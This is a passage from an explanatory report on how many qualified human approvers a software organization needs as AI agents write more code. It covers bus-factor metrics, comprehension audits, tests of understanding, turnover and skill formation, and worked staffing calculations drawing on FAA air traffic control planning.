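Some developers objected that the algorithm gives too much credit for old work. In six projects, they said the people it named had since handed over to others. A developer of the programming language Clojure said that with old enough code, "even the original author will have to approach it with essentially fresh eyes". The algorithm also treats all files as equally important, so losing the only expert on logins counts no more than losing the only expert on a rarely used web page.

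### Knowledge from reviews and meetings

Ben may know the tax file well because he has reviewed Ada's changes to it for years, but the score doesn't count those reviews. Jabrayilzade and colleagues raised this objection in their 2022 study, giving the example of a senior engineer who hardly writes code but reviews it and takes part in discussions. The 269 engineers they surveyed ranked code reviews second, after saved changes, as a way of creating and sharing knowledge.

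The researchers built a version of the algorithm that also counts reviews and meetings, and that halves the value of each contribution about every five months. They compared its results with engineers' estimates for 13 projects at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The new version's bus factors were off by an average of 5.46 people, compared with 5.80 for the 2016 algorithm, so neither is accurate enough to plan a roster of three or four.

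The comparison was a weak test of whether reviews matter, because the company had recorded few of them. For seven of the eight projects where engineers had listed their key colleagues, both versions picked the same people. The versions found only 39% of the colleagues on those lists.

Most engineers in the survey also thought a project would be in trouble before 20% of its files had lost their experts. With a limit of 20% instead of half, the invented system's truck factor falls to one, because Ada's departure alone leaves 30% of the files without an expert.

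Giving credit for reviews has become riskier since 2022. The new formula gives a review half the weight of a saved change, however carefully the reviewer read the change, so Ben's score would rise if he approved a hundred agent-written changes without looking at them. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' accounts, describes review changing from a conversation between developers into a check on generated code. That kind of review would teach the reviewer less, even when the reviewer does read the code.

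### How AI-written code affects expertise scores

The scores assume that someone who has changed a file many times has learned how it works. That assumption is now doubtful for a large share of new code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it.

The scores depend on whose account the agent uses. Suppose Ben asks an agent for four more changes to the tax file and saves them under his own name without reading them. They bring his total to nine, so he counts as an expert. If he does the same with the other two files that only Ada knew, the number of files with two experts rises from two to five, although Ben has learned nothing.

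If the agent has its own account, the 2016 algorithm can count the agent as an expert. *Bus Factor Explorer*, a later tool by Klimov, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), removes accounts that GitHub labels as bots. A file that only an agent has worked on then has no expert, which is more useful. But the tool can't detect agents that work through people's accounts, as they did at Manji's startup. It also lets users select people and see how the bus factor of each file would change if those people left.

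*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) tried to correct for AI-written code. The researchers first found program files on GitHub that linked to a ChatGPT conversation, and compared the code in the conversation with the code in the file. On average, 39% of the code was an exact copy.

They then applied this rate to 24 well-known projects. For each developer, they picked between 10% and 50% of the files at random and removed credit for 39% of the lines the developer had added to them. They used a newer expertise score that accounts for lines added, who created the file, the file's size and the time since the developer last changed it.

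The individual scores fell only slightly, by an average of 0.126 from 2.842, but 87 of the 120 recalculated truck factors changed, and 86 of those went down, with a median drop of two people. When half of each developer's files were affected, the truck factor of Microsoft's code editor VS Code fell from 18 to 16. The web framework Vue's truck factor stayed at two throughout.

The study shows how much the truck factor changes if people learn nothing from the lines they copy from AI. Cury and Avelino assumed this, so the study doesn't measure how much understanding anyone lost. Their correction would also be too small for agents that write whole changes. A developer's score for a file depends on the logarithm of the lines they added, so attributing 90% of those lines to AI would lower the score by only about 0.5. The developer would still get full credit for creating the file and changing it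 recently.

### Whether authorship is still evidence of understanding

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that no such correction can work. Wheeler starts from the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that programmers build a "theory" of a program, a working understanding of what it does, why it has its present form and how to change it safely. Writing code used to force people to build at least part of that theory, so authorship was decent evidence of understanding. Now a person can merge an agent's code after studying it closely, after skimming it or without opening it, and the authorship record is the same in each case. Wheeler concludes that authorship no longer provides any evidence of understanding, however contributions are weighted.

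The first part of this is right, but the conclusion is too strong. A record can be compatible with every level of understanding and still make some levels more likely than others. Height, for example, helps predict who plays basketball well, even though some tall people are terrible at it. Wheeler also dismisses weighting contributions by how deeply people reviewed the code or how long they worked with it. Those are separate evidence about what someone did, and they could be informative even if authorship weren't.

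The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, 2026). Thirty-five students, academic staff and software developers completed programming tasks with and without an AI chat tool, then searched the code for faults that Oertel had planted. On average, they found 11% more faults and finished 20% faster when they had written the code themselves than when they had generated it. Participants who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

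In this experiment, writing code by hand gave people a fairly modest advantage over asking an AI for it. That doesn't fit well with the claim that authorship has become uninformative, but the participants had only just generated the code, in a chat they had to steer. Someone who merges code an agent wrote overnight will probably understand much less of it, and may have forgotten most of that six months later.

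Wheeler acknowledges that the paper's other evidence is indirect. It includes a trial by the research organization METR in which developers using early-2025 AI tools were about 19% slower but believed they were about 20% faster. The result is weak evidence about authorship, but it's a good reason not to fill a roster by asking people whether they understand the code.

Wheeler also predicts that some systems will have a high truck factor but developers who understand little, and that these systems should take longer to repair after unfamiliar failures. If they don't, the argument could be wrong. Nobody can test this properly yet because it requires a measure of how well a whole team understands a whole system, ideally one that runs continuously without disturbing people's work. Wheeler does not build such a measure, and warns that people could learn to score well on it without understanding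 the system and that precise measurement may never be possible.

Until a better measure exists, the truck factor is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If only one person has ever changed a file, the team should find out whether anyone else understands it. The team also has to check when five people have changed a file with the help of agents, because it may be that none of them understand it.

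### A bus factor of zero

In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) uses the title term for the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands. In the extreme case, there is a part of the system that nobody understands. AntwaneB (2025), in *"AI first" and the Bus Factor of 0*, argues that this makes it a mistake to generate code without reading it. Newcomers to a project could once count on a mentor or documentation, but with generated code they can only ask an AI that has no record of writing it.

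Thought Eddies (2025), another blog, replied that programmers often had to learn old code from nothing long before AI could write any. Interviews by Jabrayilzade and colleagues support this. Eight of the 12 engineers had needed to revive a project that nobody understood any more. One recovery took up to six person-months, and some teams had to rewrite parts of the software from scratch. A company can therefore often recover from a bus factor of zero, but doing so could easily take more work than it saved by not reading the code.

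An engineer who has left may still take a call to explain a change, but *Agentic process evidence* points out that no colleague remains to explain it when an agent's session ends. A team can keep a log of the session or ask a newer agent what the code does. The answer may well be right, but the team may not be able to tell. Willison (2026) quotes a scene by Florian Herrengt in which two colleagues ask Claude where some data comes from and don't know whether to believe the reply. An approver in that position can't judge a change to the data either.

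By the usual definition, a project stalls when its bus factor reaches zero, but agents can keep it going. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that some developers who can't understand generated code return its faults to an agent and rely on automated tests to check the repair. An organization working this way may keep releasing new versions on schedule without a qualified approver.

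Code that nobody understands will still need changes. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 projects for at least six months. The agents' files later received 1,543 changes and the human-created files 1,695, about three per file in both groups. A company that requires human approval will need someone who can judge each such change.

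People disagree about how much an approver has to understand. Goedecke argues in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* that nobody can fully understand a large system with high staff turnover, and that engineers there do the best they can in their own area. CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) responds by defending Naur's view that a program's theory can't be recovered once it is lost. The revived projects suggest this view is too pessimistic, although the rewritten parts fit it well.

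For a roster, Goedecke's standard is roughly the right one, provided that approvers also know what else depends on their part of the system.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test understanding directly. The proposal is for leading AI companies, where agents do a growing share of the research, but much of it could apply to other software.

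Each audit covers one contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes. Independent auditors study the work and then question the people responsible for it in a meeting of up to 90 minutes. They give short notice so that nobody has time to cram. Participants may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them.

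The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process the team followed, and good familiarity with the results and their analysis. They don't expect anyone to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. For every important question, at least one person has to give an adequate answer, based on what they understood when they approved the work.

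Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose program automatically tests versions of a model and promotes the best one. All the team's code changes have passed tests and human review. The team lead describes the design well and says that the program leaves out any test run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where the code does this, the team discovers that it instead fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore have won. Nobody knows whether one has, and the team fails the audit.

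The paper doesn't fix how often audits should take place. Auditors would have a budget and choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sudden rise in output with little human review. For random audits, the number needed to find at least one failure with probability P is:

number of audits = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − share of contributions that would fail)

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 10% would fail, it takes 44 audits to have the same chance. A company that passes 17 audits in a row could still have a 10% failure rate, since a company with that rate would pass all 17 about one time in six.

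The consequences depend on the result:

- A conditional pass sets a deadline for filling a less critical gap in understanding.
- A failure pauses the release of everything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem.
- Repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, suspend the responsible unit's right to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases.

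Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The company is not allowed to discipline individuals for failing, which should make people more willing to admit what they don't know. If an expert leaves, the people extending that person's work have a set time to show that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

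Nobody has tried these audits yet. The proposed pilot would involve 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That comes to roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, which is reasonable for a company building potentially dangerous AI but too much for most billing programs.

The audits would also have to change before they could certify approvers. A team passes if its members can together answer all the questions. If Ada can explain taxes and Ben can explain payments, they pass together even though neither can approve the other's changes. To establish a quorum of two, the auditors would have to question Ada and Ben separately on the same material.

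An approver also needs good judgement, in addition to understanding the work. In a second fictional case, an engineer reruns a test that gave strange results and reports only the second run, without a good reason for excluding the first. The engineer passes the audit because it treats this as poor scientific judgement by someone who understands the work. An approver with the same poor judgement might let a wrong change through.

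### Cheaper tests

A company can test each approver in much less than 45 hours. The quickest option is a short quiz. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of how people understand code with and without AI, gave participants four multiple-choice questions about each piece of code they had read, covering what it does, its structure, what it would produce when run and how to maintain it. Participants had two to three minutes and no AI help. A quiz like this can identify someone who hasn't read the code, but people can guess, and someone has to write new questions whenever the code changes.

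Asking an approver to explain a change is more flexible. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) warns that teams may lose track of both how their code works and why they built it that way, so the questions should cover both. As with the fictional test program, the first answer may be fluent but wrong. Ben could ask Ada to predict what happens to an invoice if the tax rate changes halfway through the month, then run the program to check her answer.

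Repairing or changing code without AI is harder to fake. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), a student's generated code worked at first, but when it needed changing, the student struggled to understand even its simplest syntax. But people can also change a system successfully without fully understanding it. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) asked ten developers to change an unfamiliar program and then sketch its structure. Of the two who completed the task, one drew a fairly complete diagram and the other missed a few key components.

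The test closest to an approver's real job is to plant faults in realistic changes, as Ghanem suggests and Oertel did. The team should use a copy of the system so that nobody can release the faults by accident. The approver then reviews the changes without AI help, and a colleague counts the faults they catch.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Short quiz | Whether someone has read and followed the code | Knowledge of the wider system, and lucky guesses |
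| Explanation with follow-up questions | Whether someone knows how and why the code works | Whether they would notice a fault unprompted |
| Unaided repair or change | Whether someone can work on the code | Gaps in parts the task doesn't touch |
| Planted faults | Whether someone notices wrong changes | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |

A test with only a few planted faults can't rank people precisely. Someone who catches 70% of faults on average will catch five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, and nine or ten about equally often, so the company shouldn't conclude from one test that Ada is a better reviewer than Ben. But ten faults are enough to distinguish either of them from Cleo, who would catch hardly any in billing code.

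The results also go out of date. The engineers surveyed by Jabrayilzade and colleagues disagreed widely about how fast people forget code, but their median estimate was that people lose half their knowledge of a file in four months. At that rate, they would retain an eighth after a year. A roster should therefore record which part of the system each person has passed a test on, and when.

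## Replacing approvers who leave and keeping their skills

When a tested approver leaves, the roster stays short until a successor understands the system well enough to approve changes. The average shortage is:

average vacancies = posts × yearly turnover × replacement time in years

Suppose the billing team has grown to six approver posts. If 15% of approvers leave each year and replacing one takes nine months, the team has an average of 6 × 0.15 × 0.75, or about 0.68, vacancies. A post counts as vacant until the new person is qualified to approve work, even if they have already started.

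If departures are independent, we can estimate how often the roster will be short with the Poisson distribution, which gives the chances of different numbers of random events. With an average of 0.675 vacancies, the roster is full only 51% of the time (e^(−0.675)). It lacks one approver 34% of the time and two or more 15% of the time.

The formula slightly overstates the shortage because it counts departures from posts that are already empty. Correcting this lowers the average to 0.61 vacancies, which matters much less than the uncertainty about turnover and replacement time.

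### How often developers leave

Annual turnover of 15% is realistic for software developers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median years of tenure with current employer*, Americans in computer and mathematical jobs had been with their employer for a median of 4.3 years in January 2024. If people leave at a constant rate, about 16% leave each year (ln 2 ÷ 4.3). This estimate would be too high if employers had recently hired many people, since new staff lower the median.

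Surveys of employers give similar figures. PwC's *Saratoga Annual HR & Workforce Benchmarking Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that voluntary turnover across all industries was 13.0% in 2025 and involuntary turnover was 3.8%. The Israel Innovation Authority's *High Tech Employment Survey* (2026) found that 4.3% of employees resigned and 2.8% were laid off in the first half of 2026, which would total about 14% over a full year at the same pace.

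The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average total separations rates by industry and region* shows a much higher rate for the US information sector, where 2.8% of jobs ended each month in 2025, or about 34% a year. At that rate, the team of six would have a full roster only 22% of the time. But the figure covers every job in the sector, and a few jobs that turn over several times a year can raise it a lot.

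All these numbers leave out people who stay with the company but stop approving. If Ben moves to another product or becomes a manager, the company's turnover doesn't change, but the billing roster loses a person. An organization should therefore count the people who leave its own approver rosters.

One departure can also make others more likely. The Israel Innovation Authority notes that layoffs lead other employees to resign because they fear the next round. Losing two approvers in the same month can leave a team suddenly unable to approve anything, even though its yearly turnover is the same as if they had left six months apart.

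### How long a successor takes to qualify

The time it takes to replace an approver includes finding someone, waiting for them to start and teaching them the system. In 2025, the companies in the PwC report took 48 days to get an accepted offer. The new person may then have to give a month's notice.

Estimates of the learning time vary. An experienced developer interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) felt confident after one month and in full control after two, while people with little experience generally needed at least another month. Feeling in control is weak evidence of competence. *Assessing New Hires' Programming Productivity Through UMETRIX* (2023) used managers' judgements instead. The best new hires took about 14 weeks to reach production-level code, and a middle group took 18 to 24 weeks. Six others couldn't deliver their work on time during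 the study. If a company has to let such a person go, it must start looking again, so the average replacement takes longer than the typical one.

Learning to review code may take less time than learning to write it. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that Microsoft developers found only 33% of the review comments they received useful when the reviewer had no previous exposure to that part of the code. By a reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average.

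This doesn't mean that four reviews make someone a qualified approver. Only about 15% of the comments pointed to a possible defect, so a reviewer could become useful without getting much better at catching faults. A successor also has to learn every part of the system, and some parts may not change for a year.

The table shows how replacement time affects the team of six if turnover stays at 15%. The outside hires take 48 days to find and a month to start. The three months for the colleague is a guess.

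| Successor | Replacement time | Average vacancies | Time with all six qualified | Time with at least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague who already knows part of the system | 3 months | 0.23 | 80% | 98% |
| An outside hire who learns it in 14 weeks | 6 months | 0.45 | 64% | 92% |
| An outside hire who learns it in about six months | 9 months | 0.68 | 51% | 85% |
| An outside hire who learns it in a year | 15 months | 1.13 | 32% | 69% |

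Managers can't do much about why people leave, but they can replace them faster by having colleagues learn the system before anyone leaves.

### Spreading knowledge through review assignments

Teams usually assign the review of a code change to whoever knows the code best. This improves the review, but nobody new learns the code. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023) is about how to assign reviews in a way that also prepares a project for people leaving.

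One measure of a project's exposure to departures is its files at risk, meaning those that at most one active developer has ever changed or reviewed. In five large open-source projects, an average of 80% of files were at risk if only authors counted as knowing a file, but 33% if reviewers counted too. The lower figure is optimistic because a reviewer counted as knowing a file after a single approval, even without commenting, and was assumed never to forget it.

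The researchers then replayed more than 80,000 past reviews. In each one, they replaced one randomly chosen reviewer with the person recommended by the rule they were testing and gave that person credit for knowing the files. They compared the results with what had actually happened, using three measures:

- expertise, the share of files in a change that its reviewers had previously changed or reviewed
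- workload concentration, which is higher when a few people do most of the reviews
- files at risk

| Who gets the review | Expertise | Workload concentration | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has reviewed the files most | +14.6% | +7.3% | +59.7% |
| Whoever would learn the most | −41.3% | −20.2% | +71.5% |
| A learner who is likely to stay | −23.6% | +0.1% | −29.6% |
| An expert with few open reviews | +7.4% | −11.3% | +45.9% |
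| A learner likely to stay if too few people know a file, otherwise an expert with few open reviews | +3.0% | −12.4% | −27.6% |

Hajari and colleagues recommend the last rule. It reduces files at risk almost as much as always choosing learners who are likely to stay, and it slightly improves expertise instead of cutting it by nearly a quarter. If the average project started with 33% of its files at risk, a fall of 27.6% would leave about 24% at risk.

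Giving reviews to whoever would learn the most had the worst effect on files at risk because many of those people soon left. The better rules favoured people who had contributed a lot over the past year, and in many different months. A company could similarly avoid relying on a contractor whose contract is about to end.

The recommended rule aims for two knowledgeable people per file because that is the smallest number at which knowledge is shared. Hajari and colleagues also tried targets from one to eight. A target of one reduced files at risk by only 4.5%. Targets above two did no better than two, partly because the measure counts any file known by at least two people as safe.

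An approval process often needs that third person, because if two people must approve and only two have the knowledge, no one can stand in for either of them. A target of three still reduced files at risk by 22.0% and raised expertise by 2.8%, but workload concentration fell by only 2.3%. For a team like Ada's, the extra cover is probably worth a less even workload.

The simulation can't show whether the substitutes would really have learned the code or caught the same faults. It also replaced only one reviewer per change. If a change needs only one approval, a learner who replaced the only reviewer would be approving code they didn't understand. The learner should instead review alongside a qualified approver, and only the qualified approver's approval should count.

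### Learning to code with AI help

Approvers can stop being qualified without leaving, because software keeps changing and they have to keep learning. If they learn with AI help, they may understand less of what they produce. Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomized experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which Anthropic published in January 2026.

The 52 participants all programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with it. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering how Trio works, what given code does and what is wrong with faulty code.

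The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it (p = 0.010). The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points instead of 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap was in debugging, which is close to what an approver does when looking for faults in an agent's code. The participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably helped them learn.

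How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who learn better may simply have asked better questions.

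The assistant used GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents would reduce learning further, because people using a chat assistant at least have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Contrary results and experienced approvers

Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one learning session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about a quarter of that. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Participants with access to AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the initial gain may not be learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments, reports that most of the benefit went to people who asked the assistant to explain concepts.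 Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

The overview also describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them do worse when they later worked alone. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These results fit those of Shen and Tamkin fairly well and suggest that approvers don't need to avoid AI altogether. Ben will probably learn more by asking an agent why an invoice gets two tax rates than by asking it to fix the invoice.

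A good record with AI help doesn't show what someone can do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who found the puzzles harder may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference.

There is less evidence about experienced people. Anthropic describes the participants in the Trio experiment as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So experienced people also seem to learn less when they use AI for something new, but the experiment doesn't show that they lose skills they already have.

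*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is slightly reassuring on that point. It found that newer cohorts of learners practiced in a style consistent with AI help, and that the change did not come from established users adopting AI. But none of these studies followed experienced approvers over months of reviewing agents' code, the case an organization would most like to know about.

### How hurried reviews reduce learning

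Approvers also learn from reviewing, provided they have time to understand what they read. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* describes several ways hurried reviews could make later reviews worse. A reviewer who skims a change doesn't learn how that part of the system works. People who spend more of their day reviewing have less time to write code, so they get less practice at the skill that helps them judge other people's. They also get less useful comments on their own work, because their colleagues are hurrying too.

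Junior developers could lose the most. When Ada explains why she rejected a change, a junior colleague may avoid the same mistake in the next 20 changes. An AI reviewer can point out the mistake, but practitioners quoted in the paper say AI reviewers rarely pass on the wider knowledge that a senior colleague would. Osmani says a junior engineer can now generate code faster than a senior engineer can check it, so Ada has less time for each explanation.

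This could get worse over time. If hurried reviews lengthened the team's replacement time from nine months to 15, then by the vacancy formula the roster would be full about a third of the time instead of half. The remaining approvers would each have more changes to review, and so even less time to teach.

These links come from practitioners' accounts, and nobody has measured how strong they are. Some of the same practitioners say reviewing AI-written code has made them better at spotting subtle bugs. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*, respondents said they were more likely to rewrite part of the logic themselves when checking a complicated AI-written change than when checking a human-written one. Rewriting takes longer than reading, but it gives approvers practice at writing code.

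### The supply of junior developers

The approvers of the 2030s will mostly be people who are junior developers now or haven't started their careers. Many people worry that companies will hire fewer juniors because agents can do much of their work, but good figures are hard to find. Pin, a recruiting company, cites July 2025 data from the job site Indeed showing that US openings for general software engineers were 49% lower than in February 2020. That figure covers all levels of seniority, and hiring had already changed a lot before agents became capable.

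Other sources look less alarming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that US employment of software developers and testers will grow by 10% from 2025 to 2035. LeadDev's *Engineering Leadership Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 600 engineering leaders, found relatively stable layoff rates. The *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) describes the problem as a shortage of skills, not jobs, and 40% of the organizations surveyed were short of cybersecurity staff. But employment can grow while the share of juniors falls, and none of these figures covers juniors separately.

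If a company stops hiring juniors, it may not notice the effect on approvals for years. Suppose it has 60 approvers and an annual turnover of 15%, so it needs nine new ones a year. Four of the nine have been coming from its own junior developers, who take three years to qualify. For three years after the hiring stops, the juniors already hired keep qualifying and the rosters look normal. After that, the company has to find all nine elsewhere.

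A company could replace approvers who leave by hiring experienced developers from other companies, but they would have to learn its systems. Juniors already at the company would have started learning those systems before they were needed as approvers. Hiring from outside also works only while other companies keep training juniors. A company could do without the extra hires if it needed fewer approvals, but AI agents have so far increased the number of changes.

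### What the remedies cost

Paired review seems to give the most benefit for the time it takes. Suppose a colleague from another team spends 20 minutes a day reading one billing change, then ten minutes discussing it with Ada. Over six months, this takes about 60 hours of the colleague's time and 20 of Ada's. The team of six loses about one approver a year, so it would need to train about one colleague a year. If this cut the replacement time from nine months to three, the team would be missing at least one approver for about two and a half months a year instead of six.

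The saving is hypothetical, since no trial has compared replacement times with and without paired review. But the Microsoft data suggest that people become useful reviewers after seeing the same code a few times. The colleague should write down any faults before hearing Ada's opinion, or the pair won't know whether the colleague could have found them alone.

Rotating reviews among already qualified people takes almost no extra time, but it does little for the roster unless it exposes them to parts they don't know. The simulation by Hajari and colleagues supports giving learners the files that too few people know and experts the rest. Sending every change to a learner would reduce expertise by nearly a quarter and still require a qualified approver to read most of the changes.

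Having approvers practice without AI takes more staff time. Half a day every two weeks is 5% of an approver's time, or almost a third of a full-time post for a team of six. The Trio experiment supports spending that time on finding and fixing faults, because that is where the group with AI did worst. Nobody has tested how much practice an experienced approver needs, or whether practice keeps them from losing skills. A company could start by having approvers do one repair a month without AI and tracking their results. Asking agents for explanations instead of finished code takes less time and may preserve much of the learning.

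A succession list, which names the next approver for each part of the system, takes an hour or two to write. There is little evidence that it helps on its own, but it shows whom to train and which parts have no next approver. Hajari and colleagues point out that succession planning and documentation usually require extra work from experts, who are already busy. Putting Cleo's name next to the payment files won't shorten the replacement time unless she also starts reviewing payment changes.

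## Calculating the minimum for one organization

An organization can combine its approval rule, workload, absences and departures into one calculation:

1. Set the quorum.
2. Calculate how many people the workload requires at once.
3. Take the larger of these two numbers and round it up.
4. Enlarge the roster until that many people are present on at least 95% of days.
5. Multiply the roster by 1 + (yearly turnover × replacement time in years) and round up. The result is the number of posts.
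6. Check that losing any one person would still leave a quorum for every part of the system.

The organization doesn't add the quorum to the workload figure, because the people in the quorum also do the reviewing.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets staffing targets for its 313 air traffic control facilities in a similar way. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (National Academies, 2025) describes three calculations for each facility. The first gives the number of controllers needed for the traffic on a busy day, the second gives the number needed to keep their average time directing traffic to five hours a shift, and the third gives the smallest permitted crew. The FAA uses the largest result. The minimum crew can determine the target at small facilities, while the five-hour cap determined the 2024 target for 78% of facilities in the highest categories.

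### A small team and a large one

The two companies in this example use the same illustrative inputs, which a real organization should replace with its own. Each approver is available on 85% of days, 15% of approvers leave each year, and replacing one takes nine months. An approval takes 20 minutes. Each person has 90 minutes a day for reviewing and can safely use 80% of it, or 72 minutes. The requester of a change is also qualified, and every change needs approval from one other qualified person, so the quorum is two.

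The small company produces four changes a day, which take 80 minutes to approve. That is enough work for 1.1 people, which is below the quorum of two, so the company needs two people present each day. The same is true for any volume up to seven changes a day. With a roster of three, at least two people are present on 93.9% of days, just below the target. With a roster of four, the figure is 98.8%. Keeping an average of four qualified people takes 4.45 posts, so the company funds five.

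The large company produces 30 changes a day, which take 600 minutes to review. That is enough work for 8.3 people, so the workload determines the minimum, and nine people have to be present. A roster of 12 has at least nine people present on only 90.8% of days, and a roster of 13 on 96.6%. Keeping 13 qualified people requires 14.5 posts, which rounds up to 15.

| | 4 changes a day | 30 changes a day |
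|---|---|---|
| Quorum | 2 | 2 |
| People the workload requires | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| People who must be present | 2 | 9 |
| Roster | 4 | 13 |
| Posts | 5 | 15 |
| Time with the whole roster qualified | 89% | 76% |

The last row shows why planning for average vacancies is not enough. The small company has one more post than its roster needs, so it is at full strength unless two posts are vacant at once. The large company has two spare posts among its 15, but it averages 1.7 vacancies and often has three or more. It would need 17 posts to be at full strength about 95% of the time.

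When vacancies leave the large company with 12 qualified people, it still has the nine it needs on most days. Accounting for both vacancies and absences, it has nine people present on about 95% of days, and the small company has the two it needs on about 98%.

Four posts would also give the small company about 95%, so the fifth is partly a result of rounding up at each step. But the 95% is an average over many years. With four posts, one departure leaves three people for nine months, and a second during that time leaves two, who are both present on only 72% of days. A company whose billing changes can wait might reasonably accept that risk and save a salary.

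An organization also has to fill the posts it funds. In an example from the National Academies, a facility with 207 controllers and a target of 204 still has to hire 20 people, because it expects 17 controllers to leave and six of the recruits to fail their training. If the large company had the same failure rate, it would need about three hires a year to replace the two approvers it loses. The FAA hires two to three years ahead of expected departures to allow for training, according to *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028*.

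### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Posts at 4 changes a day | People present at 30 changes a day | Roster at 30 changes a day | Posts at 30 changes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| 10 minutes per approval | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 35 minutes per approval | 5 | 15 | 21 | 24 |
| 120 review minutes a day | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
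| 72 review minutes a day | 5 | 11 | 16 | 18 |
| 70% utilization | 5 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| 90% availability | 4 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| 80% availability | 5 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| 30% turnover | 5 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| 3 months' replacement time | 5 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| 15 months' replacement time | 5 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Two approvals from people other than the requester | 6 | 17 | 23 | 26 |

Of the inputs the large company has to estimate, the time per approval affects the answer most. It is also one of the hardest to estimate, because nobody has established how long an approver needs to read AI-written code properly. The number of review minutes is somewhat better known. The median developer reported a range of 72 to 120 minutes to Newman and colleagues, and moving from one end to the other changes the answer by six posts.

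The length of a review hardly affects the small company's minimum, because its quorum stays the same. Its managers therefore have less reason to worry about measuring review times than about whether the people on the roster are really qualified.

Turnover and replacement time matter more than they appear to, because the posts cover only the average number of vacancies. If turnover doubled and the large company kept 15 posts, it would have at least 13 qualified people less than half the time.

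Several inputs can also get worse together. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%. If both increases applied to the large company, it would need 32 people present instead of nine. This is probably an overestimate, because "review time" may include time spent waiting for a reviewer.

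A single input can greatly change a staffing target, as it has in air traffic control. The FAA's finance office and a joint group of managers and union representatives calculated almost the same daily need for 2024, roughly 6,700 and 6,800 controllers. To allow for days off and other duties, the finance office multiplied its figure by 1.82, for a target of 12,242, while the joint group used 2.14, for a target of 14,633. In its plan for 2026–2028, the FAA replaced its previous multiplier of 2.14 with 1.87 and lowered its target from 14,633 to 12,563. PolitiFact reports that the controllers' union prefers the model that calls for more staff.

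The two groups disagreed little about absence. Their figures imply that controllers are off work for 17% or 18% of their paid hours, so 85% availability is a reasonable starting point. Almost 90% of the difference between their estimates came from the time they set aside for training, meetings and similar duties. The finance office used timekeeping records, which can't show how much training people skipped because of understaffing. The joint group relied partly on the time the rules required. The National Academies concluded that the office's estimate was probably too low and the group's too high.

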